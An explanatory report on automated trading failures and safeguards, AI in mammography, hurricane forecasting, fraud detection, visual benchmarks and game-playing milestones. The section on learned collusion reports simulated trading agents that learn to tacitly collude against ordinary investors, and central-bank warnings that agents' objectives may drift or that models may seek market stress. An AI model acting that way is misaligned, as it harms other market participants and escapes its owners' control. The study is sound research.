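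Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the eighth server received orders with the setting switched on and began sending small orders without stopping.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price changed by over 10%.

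Staff had several chances to stop this. From 8:01, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees could see a huge position building up in one account, but the monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

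The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions had built up evenly, Knight would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block at that point would have cost very little. Even with the limit displayed, a person watching the screen could hardly have read the number in time.

Knight's failure came from a fault in one firm. Other traders mostly traded with it as usual, and cutting its connection to the exchanges would have stopped the faulty orders immediately. In the flash crash, the main programs worked as designed, and the damage came from how they reacted to each other. Testing each program separately would probably not have revealed the problem. Disconnecting the fund's program earlier might have helped, but its individual orders were ordinary in size and price, so nobody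 had an obvious reason to do so.

### Checks, limits and pauses

| Safeguard | What triggers it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Broker's or exchange's software finds an order that is too large, mispriced or over a limit | Microseconds |
| US price band for one share | Exchange software rejects trades outside a range around recent prices | At once, with a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
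| US market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | At once, for 15 minutes or, after a 20% fall, the rest of the day |
| Kill switch | Staff at a firm or exchange, or a preset limit | Seconds or minutes if a person has to decide |
| Testing | The firm, before it uses an algorithm | Days or weeks |

Pre-trade checks can catch faults like Knight's if they cover the last program an order passes through. Most of Knight's checks came before the program that split orders, where the fault occurred. The firm did not compare the number of shares leaving that program with the number customers had ordered.

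A partial check can still prevent most of the damage. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The order produced 711 warnings in a single window, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling through them. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of the order and passed the rest to a program that would have sold it gradually over the day. The trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of sales, which briefly pushed down several European markets. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

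The price band for most large US companies is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. These bands replaced an earlier system after the flash crash. They would have prevented the one-cent trades, but they do not stop a steady decline. If a share loses 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price, so the lower band stays below the price as both fall. The committee that runs the bands intends to propose them for overnight trading too, according to the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*.

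Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading when the market as a whole falls sharply. During the 2010 flash crash, the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell by about 9% at most, so trading continued. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7% and switched to the S&P 500, which had fallen 8.6% at its lowest point in the crash. The current rule would therefore have halted the market, although much of the damage happened within a few minutes.

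Pausing trading in one security can disrupt the pricing of another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds. A fund's share price normally stays close to the value of what the fund owns because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Traders couldn't rely on this strategy while one side of the trade was paused, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

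A kill switch can also leave a firm exposed to losses, because it cancels the firm's orders but not the trades it has already made. The firm can't reduce that risk until it reconnects, so staff may hesitate to use the switch. The SEC found that Knight had no guidance on when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so the technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading.

### Do circuit breakers draw prices towards the trigger?

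If investors expect trading to halt after a 7% fall, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 6%, before trading stops. Their sales can push the market down to 7% and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and make a fall to that level more likely.

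A striking example is the rule China introduced in January 2016, which paused trading for 15 minutes after the CSI 300 index fell 5% and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached the 7% limit about six minutes after the pause ended. On 7 January it did so about two minutes after the pause, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

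In the United States, the 7% breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The index never reached the next threshold of 13%, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. Part of the difference may be that the American thresholds are six percentage points apart and the Chinese ones only two, so a Chinese investor who saw the first pause could reasonably expect the second. But three of the four American halts are a weak test of the magnet effect, because they came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for a rush towards the threshold. The Chinese case isn't conclusive either, because a weakening economy and currency also frightened investors.

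### What the rules require

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block clearly erroneous orders and any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

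The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order-splitting program malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. According to the SEC, requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. Its trading loss was much larger and had already forced it to accept a rescue by other investors.

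European Union rules, in force since 2018 under a law called MiFID II, are more specific about algorithms. A firm must test each one away from the live market before using it, then introduce it under preset limits, such as a cap on order size. The firm also needs a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges must be able to reject faulty orders, slow the flow of messages and halt trading. Firms that act as market makers must sign an agreement to keep quoting for much of the day, though exceptional circumstances can excuse them.

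At its actual pace, Knight would have made about 7,400 unwanted trades in five seconds, and the loss would have been serious but survivable. The EU rules also require pre-trade limits, so the alert is a second safeguard. Neither set of rules requires tests of how hundreds of separately approved programs behave together, as they did in 2010.

### Programs that learn to collude

All these safeguards look for errors, extreme prices or excessive orders. A learned program could harm other investors without producing any of them.

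In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulate a market in which several programs know what an asset is worth and choose how heavily to trade it. Heavy trading moves the price towards the true value, which reduces everybody's profit. The programs use reinforcement learning with their own profit as the reward. They can't communicate, and their instructions don't mention cooperation. They still learn to trade less aggressively than they would if they were competing, and earn more as a result.

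Dou and colleagues found two ways in which this happens. The first depends on punishment. Suppose two programs each earn $6 a round when both hold back and $4 when both trade heavily, while one that trades heavily alone earns $9. If both respond to a suspicious price by trading heavily for the next three rounds, a program that trades heavily alone gains $3 once and then loses $2 in each of those three rounds, so it earns more by holding back. If random trading by other investors hides the heavy order half the time, the expected loss falls to $3, which equals the gain, and the incentive to hold back disappears. In the simulations, this kind of collusion appeared only when there was little random trading and prices did not already reflect most of the available information.

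The second mechanism is a learning error. Large orders can produce large losses through bad luck. A program that suffers such a loss lowers its estimate of the profit from heavy trading and tries it less often, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky result does less lasting harm because the program repeats the action and soon learns its true value. Programs with the same bias all end up trading cautiously. This happened even with a lot of random trading, so noise in the market does not prevent it.

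In both cases prices reflect less of what the programs know, and ordinary investors trade at worse prices. No circuit breaker would trigger, because the market looks calm. Competition law is also poorly suited to this problem, since it usually requires evidence of an agreement. But the simulation used simple programs that trained for a very long time in a market whose basic conditions never changed. Real firms keep replacing their programs, and a newcomer could profit by trading more heavily. The study shows that learned collusion is possible, but it doesn't show that it is happening on any exchange.

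### Many agents, one model

Regulators also worry that AI agents will sell at the same time. Suppose 100 funds each have a 5% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about 5 sell on a typical day, and 20 or more sell on fewer than one day in a million. If they all follow the same model, all 100 sell together on 5% of days and none sell on the rest. Examining one fund at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, because each fund sells on 5% of days in both cases.

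Partial similarity matters too. For n funds that each sell with probability p, the variance in the number of sellers is

n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two funds' decisions. With independent funds, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.2 sellers. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 7.2. This understates the danger in a real market, because the first sales lower the price and may cause other funds to sell.

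The Bank of England has become steadily more concerned about this. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) also raised the possibility that models would learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but he named herding as a potential risk, as Les Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. The Bank rejected this in an April 2026 letter that pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

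Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, set out the problem more fully in a speech that June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She warns that agents which respond to the same triggers in similar ways could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from what their owners intended. She doubts that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. She mentions possible remedies, including building public policy goals into the agents' objectives, and market-wide limits or kill switches for use if faulty AI models cause a collapse. A kill switch would need care, because switching off every AI agent would also remove those that were buying. That could worsen the collapse, much as automatic cuts in demand raised the voltage further during the Spanish blackout.

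The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are studying which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In their Project Logos, they have agents based on large language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and observe what the agents do. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes the project but gives no results.

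The warnings were sharper by November, when Hall said trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buy and sell offers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that agents could speed up withdrawals and sales even when each works as intended. The committee still considers the use of agents in critical financial functions limited, and only 2% of firms in an October survey had given them broad autonomy.

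### Is any of this new?

Trading programs sold together long before they could learn from data. In October 1987, many US funds followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which meant selling share futures whenever prices fell. Their sales contributed to a one-day drop of 22.6% in the Dow. In August 2007, hedge funds with similar mathematical models suffered heavy losses within days as some of them sold the same shares. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that AI agents are another form of algorithmic trading and that existing safeguards will work on them. A price band or capital limit applies to an order whether a language model, a fixed rule or a person produced it.

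AI agents might herd less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of human traders. The models relied more than people on their own information and less on what others had done, although they could be led to follow the crowd when told to maximise profit. These experiments test only imitation, though, and copies of one model that ignore each other may still sell together because they read the same news and reach the same conclusion.

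I find the sceptics convincing about sudden crashes, because circuit breakers respond to falling prices largely regardless of the cause. They are less convincing about spotting the danger beforehand. The rules of portfolio insurance were public, so anyone could work out before the 1987 crash, as some people did, that its users would sell into a falling market. Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights when it will sell, and many firms may build their agents on the same few commercial models. EU firms already have to identify the algorithm behind each trade, but they choose the identification codes themselves, so two firms whose agents run on the same language model would report different codes.

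## Finding patterns in scans, weather data and payments

Programs that look for tumours or stolen cards use a trained network to calculate a score from the data, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a set threshold. The tumour programs have helped radiologists find more cancers, but on their own they do not reliably beat specialists. The evidence that AI outperforms humans is stronger in weather forecasting, where a learned model has predicted the paths of hurricanes more accurately than the official US forecasts.

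### From a score to an alarm

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as suspicious and harmless. When it examines a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), its input is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. The first layers of the network typically respond to small features such as edges and bright specks. Later layers combine these into larger shapes, and the last layer adds up the evidence in a single number, s. A standard formula turns s into a score between 0 and 1:

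score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score is 0.5 if s is 0, 0.88 if s is 2, and 0.02 if s is −4. A fraud program can work the same way, but its input is a list of facts about a payment, such as the amount, the country and the time since the card was last used.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the program raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the program catches, and specificity is the share of healthy or innocent cases it correctly passes. Suppose a program scores the mammograms of 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer.

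| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 80% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 60% | 99.5% |

The program is the same in all three rows, so its sensitivity means little unless we also know its specificity. Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare programs without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen scan showing cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy scan. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect program.

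### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

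| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. At the AI group's higher sensitivity, screening finds about 40 more of every 600 cancers, with no more false alarms. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) add in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

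The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval was 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial's main aim was to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, which it narrowly did.

The higher sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 women screened with AI and 52,872 without it. Together with the rates in the table, these imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared afterwards. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Chance could explain some of the mismatch, since the two groups may not have had the same number of cancers. Some of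 the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would not have caused symptoms for years, if ever. Finding such a cancer raises the sensitivity whether or not it helps the woman.

The trial also does not show that AI alone beats radiologists. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group, so the result depends partly on how doctors respond to the AI's advice.

### AI alone against specialists

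Ciurescu and colleagues combined nine studies in which AI read mammograms without a radiologist, and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. The sensitivity is almost the same as that of the two radiologists in Sweden, but AI would raise false alarms for 76 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 for the radiologists. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different women and followed them for different periods. A higher threshold for flagging a mammogram would reduce false alarms, but AI would also miss more cancers.

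Results also vary widely between studies. The average AUC across 14 of them was 0.89, but Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that a screening programme can't rely on the average and has to test the software on its own patients first. They found no sign that newer studies reported higher accuracy.

Results from other comparisons depend on the task and which doctors took part. Some of the comparisons in the table come from *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of studies that compared AI with doctors.

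| Task | Measure | AI alone | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in Singapore | AUC | 0.93 | 0.90 (consultants), 0.85 and 0.84 (trainees) |
| Chest X-rays in an emergency department | Sensitivity | 64% | 84% (expert radiologist), 49% (emergency doctors) |
| Critical findings on chest X-rays, simulated reading | Sensitivity | 95% | 84% (radiologists) |
| Fractures, with CT scans as the answer key | Sensitivity | 82% | 92% (a radiologist) |
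| The same fractures | Specificity | 69% | 88% (the same radiologist) |
| Lung nodules on CT scans | Sensitivity | 80–89% | 90–94% (two radiologists) |

The Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, describes the program as significantly better than consultants. Its own figures do not support this, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The program's lead over trainees was significant. Similarly, in the emergency department study, the program beat emergency doctors but not the expert radiologist. The claim that AI outperforms doctors could be true of both studies and still tell us little about how AI compares with the best doctors.

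*Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* pooled studies that tested AI programs and radiologists on the same data. The programs' average AUC was 0.018 higher than the radiologists', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People and programs often miss different things. In the lung study, *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, the radiologists had most trouble with faint, hazy nodules. The two commercial programs did worse on scans with many nodules, on nodules near the centre of the lung and on large masses, which people rarely overlook. The programs also raised 5 to 8 false alarms per scan, compared with 2 to 4 for the radiologists.

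Programs may also detect cancers that radiologists have missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not detected at screening. If about a tenth of all mammograms get the top score, as is usual on such scales, this is far better than chance. But a clinic that called back every woman with a score of 10 would also call back nearly a tenth of healthy women. This helps explain why such programs are more useful for choosing which scans need a second reader than for deciding whom to call back.

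### Programs that fail at a new hospital

A program can do well at the hospital that supplied its training data and badly elsewhere. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies that tested programs on outside data, and all six found worse results there. Some losses were small. One program's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, perhaps because it had trained on good data from several hospitals. Another program kept its sensitivity of about 85% when researchers tried it on older accident patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means false alarms rose from 6 to 30 for every 100 patients without the condition.

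One cause is that the network learns a shortcut. Suppose a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine mainly for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so 60% of portable scans show pneumonia but only 10% of the others do. Portable scans look slightly different, so a network can reduce its training errors by recognising the machine. At a second hospital, which uses portable machines for everybody, the network would raise many false alarms. Researchers would not discover this by testing the network on new scans from the first hospital, because the shortcut works on those too. *Toward universal representations of the living* reports that pneumonia programs have relied in this way on traces of the scanner's brand and on local procedures.

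KataGo's failure to recognize rings of stones was a similar problem, but people had to search for it. In medicine, an ordinary change of scanner or patients can expose this kind of weakness.

Updates can also change a program's behaviour. In the study of mammogram scores, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version, which the Swedish trial used.

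### Hurricane tracks

Conventional weather models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations of physics to predict what happens next, which requires a supercomputer. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that learned models start from the same observations but use relationships between pressure, wind and temperature that they learned from decades of past weather. To forecast several days ahead, a learned model predicts a short step, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next.

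Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. According to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. This speed makes it practical to run 1,000 different forecasts for each storm, up from 50 in 2025. If the storm passes over a town in 200 of them, the estimated risk there is 20%. A larger set is also more likely to include rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 200 has a 22% chance of appearing in a set of 50 forecasts and a 99% chance of appearing in a set of 1,000.

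Hurricane forecasting is a good test of AI against human experts because the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes an official forecast for every storm every six hours, and the storm's actual path soon shows how accurate each one was. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts for 2025 with those of many models. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

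| Time ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic and 27% smaller at four days in the eastern Pacific. Across eight lead times in each ocean, DeepMind was more accurate in 13 of 16 cases. At three days in the Atlantic, a simple formula based on the storm's current motion and how past storms moved, with no information about the surrounding weather, missed by 293.5 nautical miles. The official forecast's error was 72% smaller than the formula's, and DeepMind's was 77% smaller.

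NHC's official forecasters used AI models in their daily work for the first time in the 2025 season, including DeepMind's. This should have narrowed the gap, because forecasters who had found the model reliable could have followed it. But it was the model's first season, so they had little reason to trust it over models they had used for years.

One season is also a small sample. The five-day figures are based on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors. Hogsett says the official forecast is more accurate than any individual model. It did outperform the main models over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, but that comparison did not include DeepMind's.

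Preliminary results for 2026 are similar. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead in mid-October. Most of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific, since the Atlantic had only one hurricane all year (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). NHC published its official check of the 2025 season in March 2026, so the one for 2026 will probably appear next spring.

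The Atlantic's one hurricane, Isaias, struck Destin, Florida, in October. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Lowry writes that three days ahead, the DeepMind model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Two leading sets of physics-based forecasts predicted landfall a day or more too late.

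The official forecasts of storms' wind speed, however, were better than DeepMind's at every lead time in the eastern Pacific in 2025 and about equal to them in the Atlantic. Other AI models have done much worse. Local 10 describes the European weather centre's AI model as good at predicting tracks but worse at predicting strength than a simple average of past storms. It badly underestimated how strong storms would become. One likely reason is that global weather data average the wind over large squares, which understates the winds in a hurricane's narrow core, where they are strongest. DeepMind's training data include records of individual storms that list their actual strength.

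Human forecasters also change their predictions more gradually. In September 2026, Hurricane Lowell's predicted path shifted towards Hawaii's westernmost islands. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error for the storm, but its forecasts jumped back and forth while the official ones moved gradually east. NHC gives up some accuracy to avoid such jumps, because officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it six hours later. Part of DeepMind's lead may therefore come from this choice rather than from the forecasters having less skill.

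The DeepMind model can fairly be called "superhuman" at predicting a hurricane's track two to four days ahead. Its lead over human forecasters has lasted into a second season, even though those forecasters are among the best in the world at the task and had the help of other models. The comparison measures only accuracy, and the forecasters had hours to prepare, so the model's lead does not come from reacting first, as a trading program's does. The term does not apply to predicting the storm's strength or to the rest of a forecaster's job.

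### Why most fraud alerts are false

Fraudulent payments can be far rarer than hurricanes or cancers. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 card payments are fraudulent, and a program catches 90% of the frauds while raising a false alarm on 0.1% of honest payments.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of about 1,090 alerts are real, or one in 12, although the program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Even a small percentage of the honest payments is a much larger number than all the frauds. The share of alerts that are real is

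(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

where p is the share of payments that are fraudulent. If p were 1% instead of 0.01%, the same program would be right in 90% of its alerts. Its makers could therefore report excellent results from a test with plenty of fraud in it, and a bank would still find that most alerts were false.

Catching all 100 frauds with the same false-alarm rate would raise the share of correct alerts only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, without catching any more fraud, would raise it to 47%. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a program that never raises an alarm would be right about 99.99% of payments, compared with about 99.90% for the program in the table.

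A high share of false alerts can still be acceptable. If each check costs the bank $10 and stopping a fraud saves $500, checking is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 2% (10/500). The 1,090 checks would cost $10,900 and save $45,000. The right threshold is harder to calculate for a cancer test, because a false alert can cause anxiety and perhaps lead to a biopsy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI called back about 22 in every 1,000 women among the first 80,033 in the Swedish trial. They found cancer in 6 of those 22, so more than two-thirds of the women called back did not have it.

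The program's advantage over fraud investigators is at least partly speed and scale. The bank has to approve or refuse most payments while the customer waits, and no staff could examine a million of them. The arithmetic does not show whether the program is also better at judging fraud, and an investigator who phones the customer can often settle a case that a score could not. The program also has to keep learning, because criminals change their methods when it blocks them, but the bank may never find out whether a payment it refused was legitimate.

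### Easy pictures that models misread

Programs that read scans or predict storms are trained on one kind of data. General-purpose models can describe almost any picture, but they still make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, grouped into sets of four close variants. One question is how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

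The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five averaged 86%. A model that was right 97% of the time and made independent errors would manage this only 61% of the time, so the five models' errors must cluster on certain questions.

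Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning did little to fix them. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score for consistent answers from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. If the model misreads the picture, further reasoning probably builds on the same mistake.

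The results do not show that people are more reliable overall. A single person answered 91% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on one try, and nobody tested whether the same person would be right 16 times in a row. The choice of questions also favoured people, because at least one of five earlier models had failed each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least three of four people had solved. The contrast between types of question is more informative. Before that selection, people did best on vision questions and worst on mathematics and language, while the models did worst on vision.

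*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), a harder visual test, found a much wider gap. Three people averaged 96% on 85 questions that required scanning a picture or following a path through it, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 11%. These models are older than the best ones in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the gap may have narrowed since. Neither test used medical scans, but a clinic that replaced a specialised program with a general-purpose model could not rely on the results of the Swedish trial.

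## How long machines took to pass human experts, and what forecasters expected

DeepMind's hurricane model beat the official track forecasts in its first season. Games took much longer. Chess took 40 years to go from the first program that played like a beginner to the first match win over a world champion, and Go took at least 30. A Go program first beat a professional when many researchers thought that was still a decade away, and only 19 months passed before a later version beat the top-ranked player.

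### Dating the milestones

In this table, a program reaches amateur level when it plays at least as well as a human beginner, and expert level when it can match professionals or titled players.

| Game | Amateur level | Expert level | Win over the best | Amateur to best | Expert to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1983 | 1997 | 40 years | 14 years |
| Go | By 1987 | 2015 | 2017 | At least 30 years | 19 months |
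| Poker | By 1997 | 2008 | 2017 | At least 20 years | 9 years |
| Stratego | Before 2022 | 2022 | 2025 | More than 3 years | 3 years |

The first chess date comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, relied on a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec but could not find his source. The chart gives a 1957 program a rating of about 800, roughly a beginner's. The expert date is the year Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs, earned the title of US master. If expert level means beating a grandmaster, the date is 1988, when Deep Thought beat one.

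AI Impacts prefers 2006 as the year machines passed the best humans at chess, because Deep Blue's win in 1997 does not prove that it was stronger than Kasparov. In 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, still the highest-rated human, 2851. That 51-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 57%. By this date, machines took 49 years to go from beginner level to passing the best human, instead of the 40 years implied by the 1997 date. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the crossing in 2005, when Shredder 9 passed human level on a home computer.

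The early dates for Go are less certain than the later ones. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 but notes that early programs had no ratings because they rarely played in human tournaments. Estimates by the Go programmer David Fotland suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987. For expert level, the table uses AlphaGo's 5–0 win over the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, which Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes as the first by a program over a professional. That is true only for games on the full board without a head start, since Fuego, a Canadian program, had beaten a leading professional on a small board in 2009.

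AlphaGo's three games against Ke Jie in 2017 are a small sample, but a version from later that year won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. If Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo beat in 2016, counts as the best player, the last step took five months.

The poker row combines different games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes Loki, a 1997 program for limit hold'em, as better than average. An earlier program, Orac, reportedly beat strong players in private tests in 1983, but nobody documented its results properly. Polaris, also a limit program, lost narrowly to two professionals in 2007 and beat a team of six in 2008. Poker has no agreed best player, so Libratus played four leading specialists at the no-limit version, and beat them. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* covers only limit hold'em and ends its count in 2015, when researchers essentially solved the game, a much stricter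 test than beating its best player.

DeepNash reached third place on an online Stratego platform in 2022, and Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer at the game in 2025. Amateur-level programs existed before DeepNash, but the first one is hard to date.

Whichever of these dates are used, chess and Go programs took decades to get from beginner to champion. The time from expert to best is much less certain, and for chess it could be anywhere from 9 to 23 years. This last stage was shorter for the later games, partly because developers could reuse methods from earlier ones, but four games are too few to establish a trend.

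How long machines take to pass human experts also depends on how widely human skill varies. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. A person can cover that range with a little practice. The range is wider in chess, where about 2,000 rating points separate a beginner from the world champion.

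### Expectations about Go

Early forecasts about chess were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. Forecasts about Go were mostly too pessimistic. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, quoted in a New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald, said in 1997 that Go might take a hundred years or more. That was a reasonable guess, since five years later no program had got beyond the level of a casual player, according to ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002).

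Go programs improved rapidly after about 2005, when researchers began to judge positions by playing out random games from them, but progress then slowed. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014), Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that solved draughts, found it plausible that a program would soon beat the best players. Ten years earlier he had not expected to see that in his lifetime. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in 2014 that a program would need another ten years to beat the best players.

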